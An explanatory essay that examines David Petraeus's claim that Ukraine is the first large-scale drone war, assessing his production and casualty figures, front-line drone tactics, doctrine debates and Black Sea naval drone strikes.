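# David Petraeus on Ukraine as the first large-scale drone war

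## What Petraeus claims, and how the claim changed from 2022 to 2026

David Petraeus, a retired US Army general and former CIA director, is one of the best-known advocates of the view that drones have made the war in Ukraine a new kind of war. Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022 with columns of tanks and trucks, but four years later both armies were doing much of their fighting with drones. In *Conflict* (2023), a history of warfare since 1945, Petraeus and the British historian Andrew Roberts wrote that the war might be history's first full-scale drone war. By 2026 Petraeus was telling NATO governments to rebuild their armed forces around what he had seen in Ukraine.

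Petraeus spent more than 37 years in the Army. He commanded the "surge" of US forces in Iraq, then US Central Command, then the coalition in Afghanistan, and he ran the CIA in 2011 and 2012. *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that by April 2026 he had travelled to Ukraine ten times since the invasion. Commanders brief him there, and he visits front-line units and factories. Few retired Western officers have such access, but it also means that many of his numbers come from his Ukrainian hosts.

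Petraeus has business interests close to the subject. RUSI's *General (Retd) David H Petraeus*, his biography at the London defence institute where he is Senior Vice-President, describes him as a partner at the investment firm KKR, a personal venture investor and chairman of the international advisory board of Advanced Navigation. This Australian company makes navigation equipment for vehicles that have to work where satellite positioning is unreliable, and it sells to defence customers. KKR led a $68 million funding round for the company, according to Advanced Navigation's *KKR Leads AUD 108 Million Series B Funding Round* (2022), and a company profile published by ION, the Institute of Navigation, names Petraeus himself among the backers. *Investing Profile*, from the investor database Signal, names eight companies in which he has invested, including Advanced Navigation and the military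 software firm Defense Unicorns but no drone manufacturers. His documented interest in navigation and software matters most for his forecast that drones will soon fly without GPS or a radio link, because Advanced Navigation stands to gain if he is right.

### The kinds of drone

A drone, or unmanned system, is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no one aboard. A person steers it from a distance, or its own software does. The word covers machines that have little in common. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is a reusable propeller aircraft that stays up for hours and drops guided munitions. The American Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, work in much the same way. A reconnaissance drone sends back video of the battlefield so that others can strike. An FPV ("first-person-view") drone is small and cheap. Its pilot steers by the picture from its camera, usually into the target, so most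 FPV drones fly only once.

The American Switchblade, which a soldier fires from a tube, also destroys itself on impact. Armies call it a loitering munition because it can circle while the operator picks a target. Long-range strike drones fly hundreds of kilometres or more to hit refineries and airfields. Naval drones are uncrewed boats, usually carrying explosives. Most FPV drones depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Fibre-optic drones avoid this by using a thin cable that unspools as they fly.

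### How the claim changed

Three weeks into the invasion, Petraeus mentioned drones only once in a long interview with Bergen (2022), *Russian forces ‘clearly have very poor standards,’ Gen. Petraeus says*. Petraeus said a well-run column does not bunch up on a highway, where a drone can spot it for artillery to hit. When Bergen asked what Ukraine needed most, he named shoulder-fired missiles against tanks and aircraft.

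On 1 April 2022, Petraeus told Fox News that the United States ought to be getting thousands of Switchblade drones to Ukraine, and that they "could be game-changers". He repeated the point later that month in Ferguson and Petraeus (2022), *‘Putin still has a lot left to lose’*, a conversation with the historian Niall Ferguson. He added that Washington had so far announced only 100 of the light version and six of the heavy one, and that he did not think production had ramped up. The conversation mentions Ukraine's other drones in a list of useful modern equipment, alongside night-vision goggles and counter-fire radar. The forecast was about half right. Small drones that destroy themselves did come to matter a great deal, but they were mostly cheap FPV drones that Ukraine made itself.

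By early 2023 Russia had abandoned its drive on Kyiv and Ukraine had won back Kherson, mostly with Soviet-designed tanks and artillery. Petraeus still described Ukraine's drones as "pretty modest in their capabilities" in Audible's *In the Room with Peter Bergen*, though he said the Ukrainians used them brilliantly to find headquarters, fuel depots and ammunition stores. He saw the future of war in a possible Indo-Pacific conflict, with stealthy long-range drones, space systems, hypersonic missiles and algorithm-guided swarms. According to Renew Democracy Initiative's *You actually can feel this battlefield*, a summary of another 2023 interview, he said that Ukraine offered glimpses of the war of the future but was not that war, and that it looked to him like the Cold War turned hot in the late 1980s.

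That is hard to reconcile with *Conflict*, the book he published the same autumn. *General David Petraeus on the Russia-Ukraine War* (Davidson and Cunningham, 2023) quotes this sentence from it: "This may well be history's first full-scale drone war." Petraeus and Roberts then offer the TB2 as evidence. They grant that the aircraft had already succeeded in Nagorno-Karabakh and that Ukraine had only a limited number, but they credit it with denying Russia control of the skies and making Russian troops far more cautious about moving.

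A limited number of one type of aircraft is weak evidence for "full-scale", and that type did not last in the role. According to a Hoover Institution essay written after more than two years of war, large armed drones proved easy targets and grew scarcer, while smaller ones took over, mainly as spotters. The phrase may not be Petraeus's own. Ard (2024), reviewing *Conflict* for the CIA's journal, describes Roberts as lead author and credits Petraeus with an analysis of Vietnam and the first-person material on Afghanistan and Iraq. Ard also reads the book as arguing that superior technology often fails to decide wars. But Petraeus put his name to the book, and his later claims about drones in Ukraine go much further.

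Ukraine's counteroffensive stalled against deep Russian defences in the summer of 2023. When Bergen (2024) suggested in *Who is winning?* that the result resembled the First World War, Petraeus agreed about the trenches, barbed wire and minefields, and added that there were also Cold War tanks and "some fairly advanced drones". He still spoke only of "hints as to the future of war".

Six months later his tone was different. In an interview from about August 2024, he told the Kyiv Post that Ukraine's production and use of drones was revolutionary, and that its ability to throw thousands of them at Russian soldiers every day was "truly game-changing". In September 2024, at a conference in Kyiv, he told The Cipher Brief that people should think of these drones as munitions rather than weapon systems. An army buys munitions in bulk and uses them up, whereas it buys weapon systems in small numbers,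 maintains them and hopes to get them back. If drones are munitions, how many an army can make and how quickly it can improve them matter most.

He also attributed the importance of drones to air defences, which were so dangerous on both sides that neither air force would fly over the enemy's troops, and drones had taken over close air support. By this time every Ukrainian battalion had a drone platoon, and Ukraine had created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of service.

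By September 2025 Petraeus had stopped hedging. "This is the future of war," he said in MacAlpine, *“Software-Defined Warfare” Has Arrived* (2025). Driving to the front had become so dangerous that remotely steered ground vehicles were bringing up ammunition and food and sometimes carrying back the wounded. Ukraine had also driven off much of the Black Sea Fleet with almost no navy. In 2023 he had placed the future of war in the Indo-Pacific, with stealthy and expensive machines, but he now saw it in eastern Ukraine, with cheap ones. The pace of change seems to have persuaded him more than any single drone. In Ma (2026), *Ukraine will have the most important defense industrial base*, he says that Ukrainian drones get new software in less than a week and new hardware every few weeks.

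In April 2026 he told CBS News that the United States had to learn a "whole new concept of warfare", and said that Western armies should replace their armoured battalions with drone battalions. He saw the real genius in how Ukraine connected its drones. A battle-management system called Delta puts positions and targets on a shared digital map, and Ukrainian forces can watch and strike almost anything within roughly 20 miles of the front.

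A month later he warned against buying drones without that kind of organisation. Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus: $55 Billion Drone Investment Won’t Buy a Fighting Force Without Doctrine* (2026) summarises his opinion piece with Isaac Flanagan about the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare. Less than two per cent of the money was for doctrine and integration, and Petraeus and Flanagan asked Congress to reserve at least five per cent for doctrine, training and force design. In 2022 Petraeus had wanted thousands of Switchblades shipped as fast as possible.

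By October, Petraeus had widened his call to "urgent revolutionary institutional change" in the US military (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*). He said in *Advarer Nato*, a Norwegian report (Hole, 2026), that no NATO country was yet making changes on the scale that Ukraine called for.

### Four premises

His statements from 2024 onwards add up to an argument with four premises:

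1. The armies in Ukraine use drones on an unprecedented scale.
2. Drones cause most of the losses.
3. Drones have changed how forces move and fight.
4. The change will carry over to other wars.

RUSI's *Episode 128* (2026), the summary of a September podcast, gives the most compact version of Petraeus's claim. According to the summary, Ukraine produces around eight million drones a year, unmanned systems cause nearly 90% of Russian casualties at the front, and traditional armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped. Petraeus is the podcast's guest and a senior officer of RUSI, so the summary restates his case and is not independent evidence for it.

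Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Ukraine could launch millions of drones and most of them could miss. The Hoover Institution essay attributes the heavy reliance on drones to neither side controlling the air. If so, drones could dominate this front but matter less to a country whose air force can win that control. Calling this the first drone war depends mostly on the premise about scale, while telling NATO to reorganise depends on all four.

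### Was it the first?

The sentence in *Conflict* does not define "full-scale drone war". A fair reading is a war in which both sides use drones every day, along the whole front and in ordinary units, in such numbers that drones are a main means of finding and hitting the enemy. A war would not qualify merely by being the first in which armed drones were used. The Hoover Institution essay traces radio-controlled attack aircraft to Germany in the Second World War, and American surveillance drones to Vietnam.

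The United States armed its drones with Hellfire missiles in February 2001 and later used them to hunt al-Qaeda in Pakistan and Yemen. Those campaigns clearly fail the test, because only the United States had drones, and it used them to kill selected people in places where it could not or would not send troops. The campaigns also could not have grown to anything like Ukrainian numbers, because each Predator needed 150 people to support it, according to the Petraeus and Flanagan piece that Small Wars Journal summarises. By contrast, an FPV drone needs a pilot and perhaps a few helpers.

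Nagorno-Karabakh is a closer case. In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces there for six weeks and used TB2s and Israeli loitering munitions to destroy air defences, tanks and artillery. The war would have a strong claim to be first if the test were whether drones helped to decide a war between two armies. It falls short on scale because it was brief, nearly all the effective drones were on one side, and Azerbaijan flew a modest fleet of fairly expensive machines.

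Ukraine counts as the first large-scale drone war, but most of the evidence for that came after the book. Had the war ended in 2022, with a few TB2s and small drones spotting for artillery, it would have looked like a larger version of the Nagorno-Karabakh war. The Hoover Institution essay, which is sceptical that drones have changed what decides wars, accepts that both armies now use them on a much larger scale than anyone had before.

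### Do the production figures hold up?

Petraeus's main evidence for scale is production, and his figures have risen steeply. In 2024 he spoke of a Ukrainian goal of one million drones in twelve months, and then of "multiples of that". For 2025 he has given a figure of 3.5 million. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Petraeus: Ukraine produces more drones than anywhere in the world* (2026) quotes him as saying at a forum in Kyiv on 3 April 2026 that Ukraine can produce seven million, while the United States struggles to make 400,000. The best outside check is Zakharchenko's *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (July 2026), which puts expected Ukrainian output for the year at six to seven million FPV drones alone.

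| Year | Drones a year | Drones a day | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 million | 2,700 | Ukraine's goal, from Petraeus in the Kyiv Post |
| 2025 | 3.5 million | 9,600 | Petraeus's figure for output |
| 2026 | 7 million | 19,200 | What Ukraine "can" produce, from Petraeus in The New Voice of Ukraine |
| 2026 | 6–7 million | 16,400–19,200 | Expected output of FPV drones only, from Zakharchenko |
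| 2026 | 8 million | 21,900 | Output "every year", from the podcast summary by RUSI |

The order of magnitude looks right. If Ukraine makes six or seven million FPV drones and adds reconnaissance, bomber and long-range types, a total of seven or eight million is plausible. But the 2026 figures all date from before the end of the year, so none can be a count of finished drones, and Petraeus does not clearly distinguish what Ukraine could make, what it plans to make and what it has made. At the Kyiv forum he said that one plant had "made" three million drones "this year". By 3 April that would have required the plant to make more than 30,000 a day, well above even the highest figure for the whole country. He told CBS News that the manufacturer "is going to make" three million in 2026, which must be the correct version. The phrase "every year" in the podcast summary cannot be literal if Ukraine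 made 3.5 million in 2025.

In September 2025, in an interview with MacAlpine, Petraeus also quoted General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, as saying "it's only 7,000 per day right now". The interview doesn't specify what the 7,000 are, but Petraeus gave the number while describing huge numbers of drones fighting drones, so he probably meant drones sent into action each day. *The front line is a factory floor*, a post on the blog of the vendor LightSource, weakly supports this reading with its estimate that Ukraine launches about 200,000 drones a month, or some 6,600 a day.

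If 7,000 a day is the number of drones launched, the figures are compatible. Launching that many every day for a year would use about 2.6 million drones, roughly three-quarters of the 3.5 million he gives for 2025. Training, reserves and drones that break before they fly could account for the rest, and the rate on one day in September may not match the year's average. If 7,000 is the number produced each day, Ukraine would have been making about a quarter fewer drones than his annual figure implies.

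His advice to treat drones as munitions suggests comparing their numbers with ammunition, which is a harder test of scale. In the same interview with The Cipher Brief, he said that North Korea had supplied Russia with a million rounds of heavy artillery ammunition. Ukraine's original goal for annual drone production was also a million, which was astonishing for aircraft in 2024 but fairly ordinary for munitions. Seven million is a large number by either standard, and these munitions are guided.

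Petraeus told the Kyiv forum that the United States struggles to make 400,000 drones, while CBS News puts American output in 2025 at roughly 300,000. Depending on which figures are used, Ukraine's planned output for 2026 is between 17 and 27 times as large as American output. The Pentagon concedes that it is far behind. Zakharchenko reports that it plans to order fewer than 200,000 drones by February under its $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme, though that covers only one purchasing programme, not national output. All these totals count an FPV drone and a Reaper as one drone each. They show how far the United States trails in small, cheap drones, but show very little about the expensive aircraft and missiles on which it has spent most of its money.

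## Reconnaissance and attack drones at the front line

In April 2026, Petraeus gave his clearest account of how Ukraine finds targets for its drones, after watching Ukrainian forces hunt a single Russian soldier near the front. According to CBS News, surveillance drones took turns following the man, and then the Ukrainians sent attack drones after him. Petraeus said "it's not going to end well" for anyone a drone has spotted who cannot get deep underground very quickly.

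### From sighting to strike

A hunt like this starts with a reconnaissance drone. For years the usual choice was the Mavic, a Chinese camera quadcopter that costs about $2,000, according to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a briefing at a Washington think tank. Its battery lasts well under an hour, so crews keep a target in view by sending up another drone before the last one must land. The target's position goes onto Delta's shared map, which an engineer described to CBS News as a sort of "military Google maps".

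Once a reconnaissance drone finds a target, a commander can choose an attack crew within range. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone puts on video goggles and flies it into the target. An FPV drone costs between $200 and $1,000 and usually flies 5 to 15 kilometres. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead, so if the first attack misses, its crew can tell the next pilot where the target went.

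The same drones also find targets for other weapons, and so contribute to some of what Ukrainian artillery destroys. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, estimates that they supply 86 per cent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders.

The parts of this system are ordinary, which helps explain why Petraeus sees the "real genius" in how Ukraine combines them. The Mavic is a consumer product, and the FPV drone is a racing drone fitted with a warhead. A soldier crossing a field is exposed for only a few minutes, and the crew that spots him may have no armed drone ready. With a shared map, another crew can reach him before he finds cover. An army with the same drones but no shared map would often strike too late. Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan made the point more generally in a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, writing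 that the winners of future wars "will not be the ones with the most drones". The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya quotes this line in *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*.

Petraeus's advice to treat drones as munitions follows from the price of an FPV drone. It is cheap enough for an army to use several against one soldier, as it would use rounds of ammunition but not aircraft. The comparison fits reconnaissance drones less well because they are meant to return, as are the heavy bombers nicknamed Baba Yaga, which began as crop sprayers.

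A gun crew can fire one shell after another, but an FPV pilot flies one drone at a time. Petraeus told Hauschild (2026), in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, that a pilot has to sit with a joystick for 30 to 60 minutes. Peterson (2026), in *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine’s Drone War*, compares the touch needed for this difficult flying to playing the piano, and reports that Ukrainian units excuse their best pilots from all other duties. An army can buy drones much faster than it can train skilled pilots. Petraeus acknowledges this limit but expects software to remove it.

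In The Cipher Brief's 2024 interview *Petraeus Praises Ukraine Innovation*, he also called drones Ukraine's close air support, a term that normally means aircraft attacking enemy troops near one's own. Peterson describes Ukrainian battalions that layer surveillance and bomber drones over a battle, much as the US Air Force stacked crewed aircraft over Afghanistan and Iraq. Drones replace only part of what aircraft do. An FPV drone can kill a soldier or cripple a vehicle, but it cannot flatten a strongpoint. Russia does that with 6,000-pound glide bombs, whose effects Petraeus called "extraordinarily devastating" in the same interview.

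### Inside the kill zone

Both armies fight this way, which has created a kill zone, a belt on both sides of the front where anything a drone detects is likely to be hit quickly.

Other accounts describe a narrower belt than the 20 miles CBS News gives. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, reports that Ukraine's Drone Line project aimed for a kill zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep. Peterson says the belt varies along the front but generally extends at least 10 miles, and he cites an interview in which a Ukrainian marine commander said Russian drones reached 12 to 16 miles into his area. An ordinary FPV drone cannot fly 20 miles, so at that distance Ukraine needs bigger bombers, carrier drones that release FPVs in flight, or long fibre-optic cables. The 20-mile figure is probably right for the reach of the best-equipped units but too high for the front as a whole.

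Petraeus told Hauschild that the front was a "death zone" where "you have to stay underground to survive". Infantry describe conditions that are, if anything, worse. According to ChinaTalk's *Ukraine War Tactical Update*, many soldiers have spent six to nine months in a hole in a tree line or in a basement, and a few have spent over a year. Some have seen so little daylight that their eyes need time to recover. In the marine commander's area, men walk 25 kilometres to their positions, which takes three days and sometimes a week. They wait for the right weather before moving. Most presumably arrive, so drone surveillance is incomplete, and bad weather weakens it.

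Wounded soldiers have to make the same journey in reverse. Petraeus contrasts this with Afghanistan, where his troops could get a casualty to hospital in 45 minutes. Russian drones also attack the rescuers. A Ukrainian soldier told the Kyiv Independent that "everything flies directly at the evacuation groups".

This is why ground robots have spread so quickly. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) says that they now handle roughly 80 per cent of front-line logistics. ChinaTalk, by contrast, says that large aerial drones bring infantry almost everything they need. Both could be right if robots do most of the hauling and aircraft cover the last stretch, but the 80 per cent figure needs a clearer definition of "front line" before it can be relied on. The use of ground robots is clearly growing. Peterson reports that Ukraine planned to buy 25,000 of them in the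 first half of 2026, more than double its total for 2025.

Fighting robots are less mature. In May 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said shooting was the least useful thing ground robots did, because aiming a gun from a moving machine on rough ground is so hard. That summer, though, a Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days while drones overhead found targets for its operator. A machine that defends one spot largely avoids the problem Bondar described. But Robert Tollast, a land warfare analyst at RUSI, told KRDO that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory.

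### Did drones stop the tanks?

RUSI's *The Future of War*, the September podcast summary, says that a dense zone of surveillance and strike drones has replaced armoured manoeuvre. Large armoured attacks have mostly stopped, but the timing does not fit well with the idea that drones stopped them.

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, writes in *America’s Drone Delusion* (2025) that neither army has managed large-scale combined-arms manoeuvre, in which tanks, infantry and artillery advance together, since mid-2023. He attributes this to both armies having lost too many of their armoured formations early in the war. Drones were still fairly scarce then. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month, a figure that *Ghost in the Machine* repeats, whereas Molloy puts average monthly use in 2025 at more than 200,000. Ukraine's armour also ran into the Surovikin line,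 which *Successful Large-Scale Combat Operations*, from the US Army War College, describes as layers of anti-vehicle ditches, concrete spikes and manned trenches. The article also attributes some of the attrition to Russia's stock of mines. Drones therefore did not stop the tanks on their own, though they explain much better why the tanks have not started advancing again.

Petraeus cites Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 as an exception to the rule. A year later, he told MacAlpine that it was the last real surprise on this battlefield, which he found remarkable given how closely each side watches the other. It was also an armoured manoeuvre, in which parts of four mechanised brigades drove into Russia and took about a thousand square kilometres when, by his account, Ukraine was already using thousands of FPV drones against the Russians every day. Vehicles could evidently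 still move fast where the enemy did not expect them.

### What share of the losses?

Petraeus told the House of Lords on 1 September 2026 that remotely piloted systems "already inflict the overwhelming majority of Russian casualties", according to the British news site UK Defence Journal. The podcast summary puts the share at nearly 90 per cent.

Published estimates vary partly because they count different things. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian MP and security service colonel, gave one figure for Russian soldiers killed and another for equipment in Ukrinform's *Kostenko*. He gave the *New York Times* a third, for casualties on both sides, in a report that the NZ Herald also carried. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* gives a widely quoted figure for equipment only, which is also reported in the press article *Engines of war*. Euromaidan Press' *Tanks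 hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026) relays a Reuters comparison of the change over time.

| Period | Drone share | What it counts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Under 10% | Casualties | Reuters, in Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | 65% | Russian soldiers killed | Kostenko, in Ukrinform |
| 2024 | 75% | Russian equipment destroyed | Kostenko, in Ukrinform |
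| 2024 | 60–70% | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed | RUSI, in *Engines of war* |
| Early 2025 | About 70% | Casualties on both sides | Kostenko, in the NZ Herald |
| Late 2025 | Up to 70% | Casualties in some parts of the front | Bronk |
| Early 2026 | 80% | Casualties | Reuters, in Euromaidan Press |
| To mid-2026 | About 80% | Battlefield casualties | Molloy |
| March 2026 | 96% | Russian casualties | Ukraine's military command, in Peterson |
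| 2026 | Nearly 90% | Russian killed and wounded | Podcast summary by RUSI |

Petraeus's estimate of 90 per cent is near the top of the range, although Ukraine's command gives a higher figure. Most other recent estimates fall between 70 and 80 per cent.

None of these figures is an independent count, and three of the rows come from Kostenko. Gigafact (2026), a fact-checking service, found that this year's reports ranged from 70 to 90 per cent and noted that military casualties cannot be verified. The United Nations keeps its own count, but only of civilian casualties, most of which occur far from the front. It attributed 34 per cent of civilian casualties in April 2026 to short-range drones.

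The Ukrainian figures are probably somewhat high. An FPV drone films its attack until it hits, and a reconnaissance drone films the aftermath, whereas a mine usually leaves no recording. When a mine stops a vehicle and a drone finishes it off, the drone is likely to get the credit. Units also have a reason to claim hits, because Ukraine awards points for them. But the error would have to be very large for drones not to cause most losses. For a reported 80 per cent to fall to half, other weapons would have to have caused more than a third of the casualties credited to drones.

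The drones' share also depends on how much the other weapons are firing. Samuel Bendett, another speaker at the CSIS briefing, said that drones were in many ways replacing artillery shells where shells were scarce or absent. Drones do seem to be far more efficient than artillery. Peterson cites one Ukrainian drone operator's figures for February 2026, which put the efficiency of artillery at 0.5 to 1.5 per cent and that of FPV units at 50 to 60 per cent. Those figures cover only one sector, and drones look less efficient in the overall totals. Ukraine's command claimed 35,351 Russian casualties in March. If Ukraine was using drones at its 2025 rate, it used about six for every Russian it says they killed or wounded, though many of those drones were scouting or attacking vehicles.

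Casualty counts also don't measure artillery's effect on people it doesn't hit. Kostenko, who supplied some of the best-known drone figures, says in The Odessa Journal that artillery still matters. When a 152mm shell is coming at you, he said, "you really start to reconsider whether it's worth going any further".

### Scrapping the armoured battalion

While calling for drone battalions to replace armoured ones, Petraeus complained to CBS News that some Western countries "think that innovativeness is giving 50 drones to an armored battalion". His reasoning seems to be that a tank unit with drones will use them to help its tanks, and will keep training and promoting people as a tank unit does.

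His model is Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, which Molloy calls the first separate branch of its kind in the world. Before the reform, Ukraine had no formal specialism for drone operators; it now has several for particular types of drone. Russia is copying the idea. Peterson cites General Syrskyi as saying that Moscow plans to have 165,000 people in its own unmanned branch by the end of 2026.

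But Ukraine has not done what Petraeus recommends. It built the new branch alongside its existing brigades, then added drones to those brigades too, with a platoon in every battalion and, by Molloy's account, whole drone companies higher up. The Kursk operation, which Petraeus admires, needed mechanised brigades. Ukraine's example supports creating drone battalions much more than it supports abolishing armoured ones.

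Eric Wesley, a retired US Army lieutenant general, argues in *Drones Are Not the Future of War* that an army must take and hold what the enemy values, and that a drone cannot "knock on a door" or secure a city block. *Ghost in the Machine* argues from history that wars for survival between well-matched enemies eventually require large numbers of people, whatever machines are used. Petraeus partly agrees. In a 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, he called Ukraine's new conscription law "maybe the most significant development", because Ukraine needed to replace its losses and staff new units. In his Lords lecture, which was milder than his remarks to CBS News, he said that unmanned systems were "profoundly changing the role of traditional combined-arms formations", which implies that those formations would remain.

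Jennifer Kavanagh, of the think tank Defense Priorities, answered Petraeus in UnHerd (2025). She accepts that drones have transformed the war but says that their main value has been defensive, so more of them will not win back territory. Her conclusion is too strong, given what drones had already done for Russian offensives. A few months earlier, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* had described Russian drones hitting Ukrainian equipment on the supply roads around Pokrovsk, which allowed Russian troops to advance rapidly after months of slow fighting. In April 2026, Petraeus told CBS News that Ukraine had gained more ground than Russia over the previous two months. Still, he called those gains "incremental", and nobody has yet used drones to break through a defended front and keep going.

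### Drones without doctrine

The United States has the money for this. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Petraeus and Flanagan applauded the scale in The Hill's *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake* (2026), then compared it with the early years of the Predator, when the military bought aircraft but ran short of trained people to operate them.

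Doctrine and integration would get less than $1.1 billion, while the minimum they want Congress to reserve would be about $2.7 billion. According to Small Wars Journal, they also want contracts that change with feedback from users, and regular reports to Congress on how fast the forces turn lessons into training and purchases. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, they had warned more bluntly that the United States risked ending up with "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare". The Pentagon has since set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Livingstone reports that Petraeus praised it in October.

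Petraeus made the argument most fully in the Lords lecture, which RUSI later published as Petraeus (2026), *The Special Relationship in an Era of Strategic Transformation*. He called Ukraine "the defining military laboratory of the twenty-first century" and said that the United States had abundant technology but had not developed a new concept of warfare to go with it. The National's *Ex-CIA chief David Petraeus warns US has technology but no strategy* (2026) took this as an allusion to the war with Iran, then entering its seventh month, in which overwhelmingly better weapons had not brought Iran to terms. In 2006 the Army and Marine Corps had rewritten their counterinsurgency doctrine, reorganised their forces and changed their training. Petraeus called those reforms "modest compared with what is required now".

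Petraeus urged Britain to be the first major Western power to make this change and then to help lead NATO through it. He expected fierce resistance from institutions, industry and legislators with an interest in existing equipment. Forces News' *UK can lead Nato's battlefield revolution after lessons from Ukraine* notes that three former heads of the British forces or army were in the audience.

Petraeus said little in the lecture about what the new concept would contain. Another UK Defence Journal report quotes him as saying that the concept must come first and that "only then can we identify the institutional changes required". That is sensible, but hard to reconcile with his call five months earlier to scrap the armoured battalions.

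### If one side controlled the air

Petraeus and his critics largely agree that drones matter so much in Ukraine partly because neither side controls the air. The war is also a slow struggle between two land armies, with thin front lines more than 600 miles long. Bronk, one of the critics, expects a war between the United States and China to be decided by combat aircraft, warships and missiles. He points out that China has the world's largest drone industry but is still buying many crewed aircraft and large warships.

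Petraeus answered in the Lords that the transformation was already under way in Russia, the Middle East and elsewhere, according to a third UK Defence Journal report. This is evidence that drones are spreading, but not that they would dominate a front where one side controlled the air. A column in War on the Rocks supports him better, arguing that drones have taken command of the air above the modern battlefield from crewed aircraft, and that the US Air Force may find air superiority very difficult or impossible to achieve in future wars. A fighter at 30,000 feet is a poor weapon against a quadcopter launched from behind a barn, but it could bomb the roads, depots and command posts that keep the quadcopter's crew supplied and informed.

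Bronk's argument is also only a limited objection to the armoured battalion proposal, because he fears that drones will take money from advanced aircraft and ships, whereas Petraeus wants them to replace tanks, which would matter little in a Pacific war. Bronk agrees that small drones have fundamentally changed infantry combat and that the US Army is behind. They disagree mainly about Europe. If NATO's air forces could break Russia's air defences in the first weeks of a war, armoured battalions might move before a kill zone formed around them. Otherwise, they would face much the same belt of drones that has kept both armies in Ukraine underground.

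## Naval drones and long-range strikes

Petraeus's clearest case of drones beating a stronger force is the war in the Black Sea, where Russia had a fleet in 2022 and Ukraine had almost no warships. In a 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, he said that Ukraine, "without a navy", had sunk a third of the Black Sea Fleet and driven the last Russian ship out of Sevastopol, the fleet's historic base in Crimea. This reopened the western Black Sea to Ukraine's grain exports, which he called very important for Ukraine's finances and Egypt's food supply.

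### What sank the ships

According to Petraeus, Ukraine uses aerial drones and other intelligence to find a Russian ship, then sinks it with naval drones. A crew on shore steers each boat by camera over a satellite link. The boats are small and sit low in the water, so a ship's gunners have little time to hit them, and Ukraine sends several at once in case some are lost. They explode at the waterline, where a hole does the most harm.

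CSIS's *Maritime Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine*, a panel discussion, attributes the fleet's heavy losses to Ukraine's sea drones and cruise missiles together. The table lists some of the larger vessels Ukraine has hit.

| Vessel | Date | Weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Saratov*, landing ship | March 2022 | Ballistic missile | Sunk in port |
| *Moskva*, cruiser and flagship | April 2022 | Two Neptune missiles | Sunk at sea |
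| *Minsk*, landing ship | September 2023 | Cruise missile | Wrecked in dry dock |
| *Rostov-on-Don*, submarine | September 2023 | Cruise missile | Badly damaged in dry dock |
| *Novocherkassk*, landing ship | December 2023 | Cruise missiles | Destroyed in port |
| *Ivanovets*, missile corvette | February 2024 | Naval drones | Sunk at sea |
| *Tsezar Kunikov*, landing ship | February 2024 | Naval drones | Sunk at sea |
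| *Sergei Kotov*, patrol ship | March 2024 | Naval drones | Sunk at sea |
| *Admiral Essen* and *Admiral Makarov*, frigates | August and September 2026 | Aerial drones, then cruise missiles | Damaged in port |

Naval drones sank three of these ships, and the three together displaced roughly half as much as the *Moskva*. Missiles did most of the damage in port, and naval drones hit ships at sea. Ukraine needed both to drive the fleet away, because ships that stayed in harbour to avoid the drones were easier targets for missiles.

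"Sunk" is also too strong a word for the whole third of the fleet. Ukraine's armed forces gave the same fraction in February 2024, but said they had disabled the ships. In *First Sea Lord speech at RUSI*, the head of the Royal Navy says that Ukraine managed to "destroy or disable" a third of the fleet, and he credits long-range strikes as well as naval drones. Petraeus repeated the fraction in September 2025, a year after his first interview.

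### What the fleet can still do

That month Petraeus told MacAlpine that the surviving ships were in a distant eastern port and that the fleet "doesn't sail at all". He was more careful with The Cipher Brief at about the same time. He attributed the claim about a single harbour to a briefing, and said that Ukraine was still picking off patrol boats and other Russian ships whenever it found them at sea, so some were evidently sailing.

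Novorossiysk harbour is no longer safe either. Gossrow (2026) reports in *Long Neptune Strike* that Ukraine hit both frigates and a Buyan-M corvette there, about 400 kilometres from the front, with Long Neptune cruise missiles on 9 September 2026. Aerial drones had hit the same frigates in August, but the missiles seem to have done much more damage, probably because their warheads are heavier. Naval drones can now reach even further east. Altman (2026), in *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi*, reported their first attack on the port of Sochi six days before the missile strike.

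Gossrow counts 17 vessels in or assigned to the Black and Caspian Seas that could carry Kalibr cruise missiles, the fleet's main weapon against targets on land. Damage has put six out of action and three are stuck outside the Black Sea, leaving eight that still pose a threat. According to The Insider's *Ukraine says it hit three Russian warships in Novorossiysk* (2026), one of the ships hit in September had recently fired Kalibrs at Kyiv.

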